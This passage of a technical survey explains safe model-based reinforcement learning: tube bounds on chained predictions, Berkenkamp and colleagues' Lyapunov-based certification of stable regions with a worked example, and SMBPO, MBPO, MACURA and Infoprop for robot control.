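P(eₜ₊₁ > Kₜ₊₁) ≤ P(some state in box t leads outside box t+1) × P(eₜ ≤ Kₜ) + P(eₜ > Kₜ)

The system can be outside the next box because it was already outside the current one, or because it was inside and moved out. The bound uses the worst state in the box for the second case. If the system has a 1% chance of having left the first box, and at most a 1% chance of landing outside the second from any state inside the first, the chance of being outside at the second step is at most 1.99%. The algorithm makes each box just large enough to keep this bound below a limit such as 10%. The boxes form a tube, and the policy passes if the whole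 tube lies in the safe set. In the example with the two outer groups, the tube stayed wide enough to include them.

The tube can become very wide. In a test on a simulated car that must roll back to gain enough speed to climb a hill, the bound on the car's velocity grew from 0.020 to 0.595 over five actions, although the predicted velocities stayed between −0.49 and 0.53. By the end, the tube gave almost no information about the car's direction. It was only slightly wider than necessary, however, since 91.6% of 1,000 simulated paths stayed inside, against a guaranteed 90%. The computing time can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables. All the tests had three or fewer, while the swimmer had eight. Polymenakos and colleagues suggest replacing the original check with the bound, but they left the combined learning system for later work.

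The bound covers only the errors that arise from chaining predictions together. It also assumes that the true dynamics are one of the functions the Gaussian process describes, with the right kernel and noise level, and no amount of computing can remove that assumption. In tests on simple simulated systems, with 300 data points each, the assumption held well enough to keep violations below the permitted 10%. But an arm that has only ever lifted foam blocks could leave the tube at the first step when it picks up a brick.

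## Berkenkamp et al. (2017): learning without leaving a stable region

PILCO and the checks built on it predict a whole trial in advance, so their prediction errors grow from step to step. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use the learned model to predict only one step ahead, but they check that step throughout a region of states. If every step from inside the region brings the system closer to a goal state, in a sense defined below, the system can never leave the region. The agent collects data inside the region and uses the data to certify a larger one.

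Danger here means the loss of stability. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car that tries new actions but must always be able to return to a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane.

### A quantity that falls at every step

A region of attraction is a set of states that the system never leaves under a given policy, and from which it eventually settles at the goal. For a pendulum that a motor balances upright, the region includes small tilts, which the motor can correct, but not large tilts where the motor is too weak to overcome gravity. A pendulum that leans only slightly may also be outside the region if it is falling fast.

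The region depends on the policy, so another policy might still recover the pendulum from a state outside it. An update to the policy can also shrink the region and leave the pendulum outside it, so an agent that keeps changing its policy has to check the region again after each change.

To find the region directly, one would have to follow the system from every starting state forever. A Lyapunov function, which Berkenkamp traces in a later talk to A. M. Lyapunov's work of 1892, makes this unnecessary. It is a smooth function v that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like the height of a bowl above its lowest point. The states with v(x) ≤ c form a level set, written V(c), which corresponds to the part of the bowl below height c. (Control engineers write x for the state and u for the action, so f(x, u) here is the f(s, a) of the earlier sections. The policy is π.) If

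v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

for every state x in V(c) except the goal, then V(c) is a region of attraction.

A system that starts in V(c) stays there. Its state has a height of at most c, and the next state is lower, so the next state is in V(c) too. The same argument applies to every later step.

The system also converges to the goal, because continuity prevents its height from levelling off above zero. A quantity can level off this way even if it always falls, as in the sequence 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, which never gets below 0.5. But among all states with a height between 0.5 and 1, continuity guarantees a smallest drop per step that is greater than zero. If that drop is 0.01, the system falls below 0.5 within about 50 steps. The same reasoning works for any height above zero.

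The condition has to hold throughout the level set. If v decreases from the current state but increases from another state with an equal or lower value of v, the system may later reach that state and leave the set.

Finding a suitable v is difficult in general. For a mechanical system, a natural candidate is its energy. Reinforcement learning offers another. Suppose that every step has a cost r, which is positive everywhere except at the goal, and let v(x) be the sum of all future costs under the policy. Then

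v(x) = r(x, π(x)) + v(f(x, π(x)))

and therefore v(x) > v(f(x, π(x))) away from the goal. (The published paper has this inequality the wrong way round.) If the remaining costs are 3, 2 and 1, for example, v takes the values 6, 3, 1 and 0. An algorithm that estimates future costs thus produces a candidate for v as a by-product.

The argument is weaker if future costs are discounted, as they are in most reinforcement learning. With a discount factor γ, the equation becomes v(x) = r + γ v(next state), and v falls only if r is greater than (1 − γ) v(x). For example, if γ is 0.9, v(x) is 10 and the cost of the step, r, is 0.5, then v rises to 9.5/0.9, or about 10.6, at the next state. Berkenkamp and colleagues used discounted costs in their experiment, so their v is only a candidate until a test confirms that it falls.

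### What has to be known in advance

The true dynamics consist of two parts, f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u). The first part, h, is a model that engineers have written down from the laws of physics. The second part, g, is the error of that model, which the agent has to learn. The method rests on six assumptions:

- The system is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The sensors may be noisy, but the method does not cover gusts of wind or wheels that sometimes slip.
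- The dynamics and all the policies are Lipschitz continuous, with known constants L_f and L_π.
- The agent observes the complete state.
- The learned model is calibrated, with error bars scaled by β and a failure probability of at most δ.
- A Lyapunov function v is available.
- An initial policy is available that stabilises the system in some small set of states around the goal.

The last assumption is modest compared with those of earlier methods for safe exploration, which relied on backup policies that were safe everywhere. Berkenkamp and colleagues object that it is unclear how to find such policies. Their own initial policy may fail badly outside its small set. Engineers can design it with the physical model h, since most such models are accurate near the resting point and get worse further away.

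In a forerunner of this method, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) showed how to estimate a fixed policy's region of attraction from experiments on a real system without leaving that region. The 2017 method also improves the policy, which can enlarge both the region itself and the known part of it.

For the safety argument any calibrated model will do. To say how large β must be, and how fast the agent can learn, the researchers use a Gaussian process and make a further assumption about g. They assume that it is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel k, centred at various points zᵢ:

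g(z) = Σ αᵢ k(zᵢ, z)

Here z again stands for a state together with an action. Functions of this kind form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Each has a norm, which is large if the function needs large weights or changes rapidly compared with the kernel. The assumption is that the norm of g is at most some known number B. A result by Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) then shows that the error bars are wide enough with

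βₙ = B + 4ρ √(Γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where n is the number of measurements and ρ the noise level of the sensors. Γₙ, the information capacity, is the most that n measurements could reveal about g. It grows with n, so β grows too, but for common kernels it grows more slowly than n.

With the made-up values B = 1, ρ = 0.1, Γₙ = 10 and δ = 0.01, β is 2.58. Reducing the permitted failure probability δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises β only to 2.80, while doubling B and leaving δ at 0.01 raises it to 3.58. A stricter guarantee therefore increases β much less than a cautious guess about B does. But the agent cannot measure B, because B describes g everywhere, including places the agent has never visited.

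### Testing a whole region at a finite number of points

The agent does not know f, so it can't calculate v at the next state exactly. It can calculate an upper bound. If the model predicts the next state μ(x, u) with an error bar of βσ(x, u), and v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, then v at the true next state is at most

U(x, u) = v(μ(x, u)) + L_v βσ(x, u)

If U(x, π(x)) is below v(x), then v decreases when the system moves on from x, despite the uncertainty. A computer can't check this condition at every state in a region, because there are infinitely many. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore lay a grid over the state space so that every state is within τ of a grid point. They measure distance by adding up the differences in all the state variables.

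Suppose that v falls by a certain amount at a grid point. At a state up to τ away, the drop can be smaller, for two reasons:

1. The height of the current state differs by up to L_v τ.
2. The height of the next state differs as well. The policy may choose an action that differs by up to L_π τ, so the state and the action together differ by up to (1 + L_π)τ. The next state then differs by up to L_f (1 + L_π)τ, and its height by up to L_v L_f (1 + L_π)τ.

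The sum of the two is L_Δv τ, with

L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

This is the largest amount by which the drop can differ between a grid point and its surroundings. The test at each grid point demands a drop greater than this:

U(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δv τ

If every grid point in V(c) passes the test, then with probability at least 1 − δ, v falls at every state in V(c), including those between the grid points, and V(c) is a region of attraction (Theorem 2). The guarantee is probabilistic only because the model's error bars might miss the true dynamics.

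The agent checks only one step ahead, but the conclusion holds for all future time. The uncertainty of one step doesn't carry over into the prediction for the next, because the agent has already checked every state the system could reach.

### A worked example

An example system has a single state variable x between −1 and 1 and the dynamics x′ = x + u. The policy is u = −0.4x, so each step multiplies x by 0.6. The Lyapunov function is v = x².

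The steepest slope of x² on this interval is 2, so L_v = 2. A change in x or u changes the next state by the same amount, so L_f = 1. The policy has L_π = 0.4. This gives L_Δv = 2 × 1 × 1.4 + 2 = 4.8. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, every state is within τ = 0.005 of a grid point, so the margin is 4.8 × 0.005 = 0.024.

At x = 0.5, v is 0.25, so the upper bound U has to be below 0.226. Suppose the model correctly predicts a next state of 0.3, where v is 0.09. If the error bar βσ is 0.05, U is 0.09 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.19 and the point passes. If βσ is 0.08, U is 0.25 and the point fails, even though the prediction is correct. The agent then needs more data to shrink the error bar before the point can pass.

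The permitted error bar shrinks towards the goal:

| x | v(x) | U must be below | v at the true next state | Largest permitted βσ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0000 | 0.9760 | 0.3600 | 0.308 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2260 | 0.0900 | 0.068 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0385 | 0.0225 | 0.008 |
| 0.19 | 0.0361 | 0.0121 | 0.0130 | none |
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | −0.0015 | 0.0081 | none |

At x = 0.15, no policy or model could pass, because v(x) is smaller than the margin. U would have to be negative, but it is an upper bound on v, which is never negative. Passing is possible only where v(x) exceeds the margin, which requires |x| to be above √0.024, or about 0.155. With the policy u = −0.4x, even a perfect model passes only if 0.36x² is less than x² − 0.024, which requires |x| to be above 0.194. If βσ is 0.05 everywhere, this threshold rises to 0.44.

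The initial safe set fills this gap. The method assumes that the initial policy stabilises the system there, so the test only has to cover states further out. If they pass, the system moves inwards until it reaches the initial set, and the initial policy can take it the rest of the way. To fit this into the proof, Berkenkamp and colleagues count the states in the initial set as having passed the test, provided that the agent takes the initial policy's action. Taken literally, this is false very close to the goal, where passing would require v to be negative at the next state. It is better understood as a label for states that the agent trusts in advance.

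The gap also appears in *safe learning*, the code that the researchers released with the paper. In a demonstration with one state variable, no state passes the test before the first measurement, so the researchers assume that all states with |x| < 0.2 are safe and start from there.

The test's margin is much larger than this example needs. The state 0.505 is as far as a state can be from its nearest grid point, 0.5. The true drop in v is 0.1632 at 0.505 and 0.16 at 0.5, a difference of about 0.003, but the test allows for 0.024. The margin is this large mainly because L_v is the steepest slope of v anywhere, while x² is almost flat near zero. In their experiment, the researchers used the local slope of v instead, which is also valid. In this example, that would let a perfect model pass the test down to about 0.04, so the initial safe set could be much smaller.

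### Choosing what to measure

With this test the agent can learn in rounds. The practical version, Algorithm 1 in the paper, repeats five steps:

1. Improve the policy using the current model.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid point in V(c) passes the test under the new policy.
3. List the safe experiments, which are the pairs of a state x in V(c) and an action u with U(x, u) ≤ c.
4. Choose the pair for which the height of the next state is most uncertain, and bring the system to that state.
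5. Take the action, observe the next state, and add the measurement to the Gaussian process.

The condition in step 3 is weaker than the test in step 2. An experiment only has to end inside V(c), even if it moves the system uphill, because the policy can bring the system back from any state in that set. Suppose that in the worked example the agent has certified all states up to |x| = 0.5, so c is 0.25. At x = 0.4 the policy would choose u = −0.16. The agent could instead try u = 0.05, which pushes the system away from the goal to 0.45, where v is about 0.20. With an error bar of 0.02, U is about 0.24, which is below 0.25, so the experiment is safe. With an error bar of 0.03, U would exceed 0.25 and the experiment would not be safe.

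The agent can thus try actions that its policy would never choose, because it can fall back on the policy afterward. This also settles when to seek uncertainty and when to avoid it, since the agent chooses the most uncertain experiment only from those that are safe even in the worst case the model allows. PILCO instead trades exploration against predicted collisions in a single cost function.

Step 1 needs some care, because finding the policy with the largest possible region is computationally intractable. The researchers train a neural network to minimise

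Σₓ [ r(x, π(x)) + γ J(μ(x, π(x))) + λ (U(x, π(x)) − v(x) + L_Δv τ) ]

where the sum runs over the grid points and J is the estimated future cost. The last term is the amount by which a grid point fails the test, or a negative number if it passes. The weight λ is fixed at 1, so the penalty alone cannot make the policy safe: a low cost in one place can outweigh a failed test in another. Safety comes from step 2, which measures what the new policy actually achieves. If the certified region has shrunk, the agent can go back to the previous policy.

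A certified policy remains safe within its region for any number of steps, so it can keep running while the computer calculates the next update, however long that takes.

### What the agent is guaranteed to learn

Safety alone would be easy to guarantee, since an agent that never leaves its initial set is safe but learns little. Theorem 4 therefore also covers exploration. It applies to an idealised version of the algorithm, which solves the policy problem exactly and extends its knowledge to neighbouring states only through the Lipschitz constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, three statements hold together in every round:

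- The certified region lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy.
- No experiment takes the system out of the true region of attraction.
- After enough measurements, the agent has found every experiment that an ideal explorer could have found, and it never lists one that perfect measurements would not have justified.

The ideal explorer starts from the same initial set and must obey the same safety rule. It can learn the height of the next state to within ε wherever it can safely go, and it always picks the best policy. No safe method with the same knowledge could do better. The theorem compares what the agent learns with what can be learned safely, which may be less than the whole region from which the system could recover. If two safe areas are separated by a band of states that the agent cannot certify, neither the agent nor the ideal explorer will cross it.

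The required number of measurements n is the smallest that satisfies

n / (βₙ² Γₙ) ≥ C q (N + 1) L_v² / ε²

where q is the number of state variables, N the number of experiments on the grid that can be reached safely, and C = 8/ln(1 + ρ⁻²). (This follows the proof in the appendix. In the theorem as printed, L_v² is in the denominator.) The number can be enormous. Give the worked example 101 possible actions, an accuracy of 0.01 and the values of ρ, β and Γ from above. With 201 grid points there are about 20,000 experiments, and the formula asks for more than 90 billion measurements, even if β and Γ did not grow. For some kernels no n may be large enough. Since β² grows in proportion to Γ, the left side keeps rising only if Γ grows more slowly than the square root of n. The third statement therefore shows that the agent will not get stuck for lack of a good rule for choosing experiments, but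 it says little about how long learning takes in practice.

### Fifty measurements of a pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical algorithm on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. Its state consists of the angle ψ and the angular velocity ψ′, and it moves according to

ml² ψ″ = mgl sin ψ − bψ′ + u

where m is the mass, l the length, g the acceleration due to gravity, b the friction and u the torque of the motor. The torque has a limit. Beyond a certain angle, gravity is stronger than the motor and the pendulum necessarily falls.

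The agent started with a physical model of the pendulum that understated its mass, left out friction, and replaced sin ψ with a straight line. The best policy for this model pushed too weakly for the heavier real pendulum and kept it upright only from a small set of states, which served as the initial safe set. A Gaussian process learned the model's errors. The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and the estimated future cost served as the Lyapunov function.

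After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial set. It lay inside the true region of attraction, which the researchers could check in simulation. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the final policy controlled it much better than the initial one. Unlike PILCO, the agent did not have to start with random trials, because its initial policy was already safe in part of the state space.

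The evidence is narrow, however. The pendulum has only two state variables, the dynamics are smooth and free of random disturbances, and the paper compares the result only with the initial policy. It shows the gains in plots but gives no numbers for the size of the region.

### From the proof to the program

The pendulum experiment fixed β at 2 instead of using the value the proof requires, because the researchers considered the theoretical error bars too conservative and wanted to learn from fewer data. They acknowledge that this gives a high probability that v falls at each single state, but not at all states together. A region of attraction requires v to fall at all of them. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that one error exceeds two standard deviations in the harmful direction is about 2.3%. If a region contains 50 places where the model's errors are independent, the chance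 that the bounds hold in all 50 is less than a third.

The pendulum can stay upright even when the bound is broken, because most states pass the test with room to spare and the grid margin adds more. But Theorem 2 then no longer applies, so the absence of falls is only an experimental result. The practical version also loses the guarantee about exploration, since it trains the policy by gradient descent and tries only actions close to those of the current policy.

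The proof also treats the Lipschitz constants as known, which raises a similar difficulty. One pendulum demonstration in *safe learning*, separate from the paper's own experiment, derives L_f, the Lyapunov function and the policy from the linearised equations of the true pendulum. This is reasonable for demonstrating the test, but a robot that already had these equations would have little need to learn a model. If the assumed L_f is too small, the margin is also too small, and v could rise undetected between two grid points.

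The choice of v limits the result even if every constant is right. The agent can certify only level sets of v, so their shape has to match the region of attraction. Suppose the true region is an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, and the level sets of v are circles. The largest circle that fits inside covers a tenth of the ellipse, and more data cannot enlarge it. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) addressed this in *The Lyapunov Neural Network* by training a neural network as the Lyapunov function, so that its level sets can adapt to the system.

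### Grids and resets

The grid restricts the method to systems with few state variables. In the worked example, 201 points are enough for τ = 0.005. With two state variables, the grid needs 401 points in each direction to keep the same τ, because the distances in the two variables add up, so it has about 160,000 points in total. With four variables, as for a pole on a moving cart, it needs 801 points in each direction, or about 410 billion in total. A computer that checked a million points per second would need almost five days for each update of the policy. With six variables, each update would take about 95,000 years.

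An adaptive grid, which starts coarse and adds points only where the test fails narrowly, helps to some extent. The separate pendulum demonstration in *safe learning* uses a uniform grid with 3,001 points in each direction, or about 9 million in total. The adaptive version starts with 501 in each direction, or about 250,000, and divides a cell into up to 16 parts along each axis where necessary. But the number of added points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the adaptive grid only postpones the problem.

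The other limit concerns step 4, in which the agent brings the system to the state it has chosen. The current policy cannot generally do this, because it drives the system towards the goal. To measure what happens at a tilt of 10 degrees and a particular speed, something else has to put the pendulum in that state. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that their rule implicitly assumes the agent can reach any state in the certified region, and that unreachable states limit exploration in practice. In the demonstrations in *safe learning*, the program avoids the problem by simulating the chosen action directly from the chosen state. If the main experiment worked the same way, then "never fell" means that none of the 50 separate steps led out of the safe region, which is a weaker result than a continuous run without a fall.

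Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) criticise the method on both counts in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, writing that it relies on manual resets of the system at each time step and on a grid to compute the safe set. They infer the need for resets from the assumption about reachable states, since the 2017 algorithm is described as driving the system to the chosen state, not resetting it. For most real machines, though, the two are effectively the same. A person can hold a pendulum at a given angle and let go, but nobody can place a car in the middle of a skid at 80 kilometres per hour. Berkenkamp et al. themselves criticise earlier methods, which tested one set of controller settings after another, for requiring resets.

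Wendl and colleagues also object to the order of learning. They count the method among those that explore to enlarge the safe set before pursuing the task, so performance can be arbitrarily poor during exploration. This description fits the idealised algorithm of Theorem 4, which chooses its experiments without regard to task performance. It fits the practical version less well, because the agent then improves its policy for the task in every round, although it still chooses its measurements by uncertainty alone.

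Later methods have removed the grid. Some use model predictive control, which looks for a safe way back from the current state, so it doesn't have to map the whole safe region. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, keeps the 2017 paper's Lipschitz and bounded-norm assumptions but replaces the certified region with a running estimate of future cost. It needs a reset only at the start of each episode, not at every step. Wendl and colleagues list learning from one unbroken run, without any resets, as an open problem.

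## SMBPO: penalising danger in short imagined rollouts

The grid of Berkenkamp and colleagues becomes unmanageable at about four state variables. Even the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot often used in tests, has 11. Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, or SMBPO, can handle such robots because it drops the grid, but it also loses most of the proof. It trains a neural-network policy on short rollouts in a learned model and heavily penalises those that end in failure. Thomas and colleagues built it on an earlier algorithm, MBPO, whose purpose was fast learning, not safety.

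### Many short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens.
2. An ensemble of neural networks learns from these records to predict the next state and the reward.
3. The program picks many stored states at random and continues from each of them in the model for k steps, using the current policy. At every step, a randomly chosen network makes the prediction.
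4. An ordinary model-free algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains the policy on the imagined steps.

SAC trains two kinds of network. A critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. An actor, which is the policy, shifts towards actions with high estimates. The model supplies so much data that MBPO can update the policy 20 to 40 times per real step, more than is usually stable without a model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most implementations also mix in some real data to limit the effect of the model's errors, using about 5 to 20 imagined steps for each real one.

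PILCO predicts a whole trial from its first moment, whereas MBPO starts its rollouts from states the robot has actually reached, so it can practise the 900th step of a task without predicting the 899 before it. On the ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC alone did after 3 million. On the hopper, MBPO needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of movement.

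### How long a rollout should be

Janner and colleagues derived a limit on how far a policy's real return can fall below its return in the model. For full-length rollouts, the part of this limit that comes from model error is

2γ r_max ε_m / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor, r_max the largest reward and ε_m the model's error per step, measured as a difference in probabilities. If γ is 0.99 and ε_m is only 0.01, the expression equals 198 r_max. No policy can earn more than 100 r_max in total, so the limit says almost nothing about how the policy will really perform.

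For rollouts of k steps that branch off from real states, their limit simplifies to

2 r_max / (1 − γ) × [ γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m′ ]

ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since the agent collected the data, and ε_m′ is the model's error under the new policy. Longer rollouts reduce the first term because they show more of what the new policy would do, but they increase the second because every step adds model error. An extra step improves the limit as long as γᵏ ε_π is greater than ε_m′. If ε_m′ is 0.9 times ε_π, the best rollout length is 11 steps, and if ε_m′ is greater than ε_π, the best length is zero.

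Without an assumption about how well the model generalises, Janner and colleagues had to set the error per step at ε_m + 2ε_π. This always exceeds the gain from an extra step, so in theory it was best not to use the model at all. They therefore measured how the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error grew more slowly for models trained on more data, which justified short rollouts.

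Experiments on the hopper were consistent with this. The best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies than shorter ones, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

### How a policy exploits a model's errors

A policy search tends to pick policies whose performance the model overestimates, as happened with the learned models that had negative friction. Researchers call this model exploitation. Random errors are enough to cause it. If 100 policies are equally good and the model's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 25 points too high. Model exploitation is particularly dangerous when the model fails to predict a fall, because it then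 also predicts all the reward the robot would have earned by staying upright.

An ensemble makes model errors harder to exploit, because a different network may predict the next step. Short rollouts also give errors fewer steps to build up. Janner and colleagues found that predicted returns closely matched real ones on the hopper, and that the model tended to underestimate returns on their other tasks. They did not separately test whether the model predicted falls.

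### How large the penalty has to be

SMBPO requires an engineer to mark the unsafe states, such as postures that count as a fall. It also assumes that every irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one within a fixed number of steps, H, whatever the agent does. This assumption suits walking robots, which hit the ground soon after they lose their balance. The main analysis also assumes deterministic dynamics.

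Thomas and colleagues then change the consequences of failure so that an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. C must be large enough that even the most rewarding path to failure is worse than the least rewarding safe path.

At best, an agent that is going to fail receives r_max for H steps and −C from then on. The discounted total is

[ r_max (1 − γᴴ) − C γᴴ ] / (1 − γ)

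At worst, an agent that stays safe receives the smallest reward, r_min, forever, which adds up to r_min / (1 − γ). The first total is smaller than the second if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and H is 10, the agent can collect a discounted reward of at most 9.56 before it fails. The penalty starts after ten steps and never ends, so its discounted total is 90.4 times C. C therefore has to exceed 9.56/90.4, or about 0.11. If H is 100, C has to exceed 1.73, because the agent can collect more reward before the penalty starts and the later penalty is discounted more. If H is 500, the minimum is about 151.

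The formula also covers tasks in which every step has a negative reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 and C is zero, the agent does best by falling at once, because it receives no negative rewards after a fall. For this reward range, the formula requires C to exceed 1.11, which gives lying on the ground a lower return than the worst way of walking.

The derivation in the paper is off by one step. In its assumption, the H steps start at the irrecoverable state, but the action that leads into that state is also a step and can also earn r_max, so the exponent should strictly be H + 1. The correction raises the minimum only slightly, from 0.106 to 0.117 for an H of 10 and from 1.73 to 1.76 for an H of 100.

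### What the safety theorem assumes about the model

If the agent knew the true dynamics, this penalty would make every optimal policy safe. For a learned model, Thomas and colleagues prove a weaker result. They assume that, for each state and action, the model returns a set of possible next states that always contains the true one. This assumption is stricter than calibration, which allows a small chance of error, and it must hold everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited.

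The agent then judges each action by the worst state in the set:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × min over s′ in the set, of max over a′, of Q(s′, a′)

Because the set contains the true next state, this estimate is never higher than the true value. An unsafe action always has a true value below r_min/(1 − γ), so any action whose estimate reaches that level must be safe. With rewards between 0 and 1, the level is zero, so an action with an estimate of 3 is certainly safe. An action with an estimate of −2 could be safe or unsafe.

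If no action reaches the level, the theorem guarantees nothing. This is likely far from the data, where the set has to be very wide to include the true next state and will often contain a fall. Thomas and colleagues consider it plausible that a suitable action exists for states the agent has already recorded. The theorem also covers only one action at a time. It guarantees that the next state is recoverable, but the agent may not be able to identify a safe action there. Berkenkamp's method avoids this problem because the agent certifies a whole region before it acts.

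The program that Thomas and colleagues tested trains the critic on the average over the networks rather than the worst case. The average worked better in practice, probably because the minimum was too cautious and hampered exploration. This choice can affect whether the agent takes a risk. Suppose four of five networks predict a future worth 50 points and the fifth predicts a fall worth −11. The average is about 38, so the agent prefers this action to a cautious one worth 30. Under the worst-case rule, it would choose the cautious one. Because the tested program uses the average, it treats safety as an expected penalty, and the theorem does not apply to it.

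### Falls during training

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a hopper, an ant, a humanoid and a two-legged cheetah. The robots earned reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. A fall counted as a violation and ended the attempt, except for the cheetah, which failed if its head touched the ground. The standard hopper, ant and humanoid tasks also give a constant bonus for staying upright, which the researchers removed so that the reward would not already encode the safety goal.

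SMBPO used rollouts of ten steps, which worked slightly better than five. After every attempt, it recalculated C from the largest and smallest rewards so far, so the penalty didn't need to be tuned by hand, unlike the one for the block-stacking arm. The researchers compared SMBPO with MBPO and four model-free safety methods. Two of these weighed reward against an estimate of risk. A third also rejected actions that looked too risky, and the fourth, Recovery RL, handed control to a separate recovery policy when its risk estimate was high.

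In five runs per method, SMBPO achieved returns similar to or better than those of the model-free methods "with a fraction of the violations". The paper plots the violations but gives no totals. MBPO learned about as fast as SMBPO but had more violations. When the researchers fixed C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower progress.

SMBPO still fails during training, especially at the start. It collects its first data with a random policy, without checking it against a model. It is told that lying on the ground is a failure, but it has to learn from data which movements lead there. As long as the model does not predict a fall, increasing C has no effect, because the penalty never appears in the rollouts. The robot then falls in reality, the networks learn from the fall, and the next policy avoids it. SMBPO reduces the number of real failures needed for learning,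 but unlike Berkenkamp's agent, it has no safe policy to start from.

Some of SMBPO's advantage over model-free methods probably comes from learning faster, which leaves less time for accidents. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) compared SMBPO and MBPO with five model-free methods on four other simulated tasks, including a cart with a pole and a small drone. The model-based methods had fewer violations during training, even though MBPO ignores safety, and the paper attributes this to their efficient use of data. Comparing SMBPO with MBPO therefore gives better evidence that the penalty itself helps.

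The same paper argues against averaging over an uncertain model, because mistaking a single unsafe state for a safe one can cause a catastrophe. Its algorithm, DRPO, predicts a range for the worst future violation. In the cart and drone tasks, it accepts an action only if the mean plus two standard deviations is within the safe limit, and otherwise uses a policy trained only for safety. DRPO had the fewest training violations in all four tasks, but slightly lower returns in some.

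Model-free methods can also reduce violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) reran SMBPO on the original four robots and compared it with a model-free method that learns to predict risk from examples of unsafe states. The model-free method did better on the hopper and the humanoid, but slightly worse on the ant and the cheetah, where it needed more examples of failure early on.

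### Stopping where the networks disagree

MBPO sets the length of its rollouts by a schedule that ignores how the model may become accurate faster in some places than in others. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) argue for deciding where to trust a model rather than when. Their algorithm, MACURA, stops a rollout as soon as the networks disagree too much.

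MACURA compares the networks in pairs. If two networks predict the same noise, with standard deviation σ, and their mean predictions differ by d, their disagreement is d²/(8σ²), so a given difference counts for less when the noise is larger. For example, mean predictions of 1.0 and 1.2 metres give a disagreement of 0.5 if σ is 0.1 metres, but only 0.03 if σ is 0.4 metres.

MACURA sets the threshold using the first step of each rollout, which starts from a real state. It finds the level of disagreement between the networks that 95% of these first steps stay below, averages this level over all rounds so far and multiplies the average by a factor the user chooses. It also limits every rollout to ten steps, since small errors add up even where the networks agree.

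On most of the standard simulated robots, MACURA learned faster than MBPO and reached higher returns. On the humanoid, however, setting the user's factor high let the policy exploit the model, as expected. Setting it very low also made learning unstable, probably because the remaining rollouts were too similar and the critic overfitted to them.

The ten-step limit is a problem for hazards that take longer to develop. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) extended rollouts to 100 steps with a method called Infoprop. The researchers observed that choosing a random network at every step adds variation that does not exist in the real environment. Suppose a position changes with a noise variance of 1 at each step, and the networks' disagreement adds another 1. After 100 steps, the predicted variance is 200 instead of 100.

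Infoprop removes the excess. It first combines the networks' predictions into one estimate with mean μ̄ and noise variance Σ, and measures the variance of their disagreement, Σ_Δ. It then draws a prediction ŝ from a random network as usual, but moves only part of the way from μ̄ to ŝ:

next state = μ̄ + K (ŝ − μ̄) + fresh noise, with K = Σ / (Σ + Σ_Δ)

The fresh noise has variance (1 − K)Σ. In the example K is 0.5, so the shortened move and the fresh noise each contribute a variance of 0.5, which gives the correct total of 1.

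The fresh noise also indicates how much the networks' disagreement obscures the true outcome. If they agree completely, K is 1 and no fresh noise is needed. Infoprop measures this loss of information in bits. It ends a rollout if a single step loses more information than 99% of predictions for real, recorded steps, or if the total loss exceeds 100 times that of a very good prediction, defined as the best 1%. For example, if a very good prediction loses 0.02 bits, the rollout has a limit of 2 bits, which it reaches after about ten steps at 0.2 bits each.

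On the hopper, Infoprop's imagined data stayed close to the real data even over long rollouts, while MBPO's imagined data spread widely after 11 steps. Infoprop matched or beat MACURA on several robots, but learning was unstable on the humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect the critic overfitted.

Infoprop assumes that the combined prediction has no significant bias wherever a rollout continues. If all the networks make the same mistake, their predictions agree, and neither stopping rule ends the rollout. The predicted spread is also narrower because it leaves out model uncertainty, so a safety method that uses Infoprop depends on the stopping rules to account for that uncertainty.

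Ending a rollout keeps bad data out of training, but it does not discourage the real robot from going where the model is unreliable. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating leaving the reliable region as a failure, like a fall. Dyna-SAuR, a safety method built on Infoprop, already does this. The approach reverses a choice made in MACURA, whose developers had warned that penalising uncertainty can keep an agent from extending the region it knows. The 2026 paper also reports a hardware test in which the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot, learned to race with Infoprop and clearly outperformed a model predictive controller after 11 minutes of real driving. The test measured driving performance, not safety during learning.

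### Models that fail at the first step

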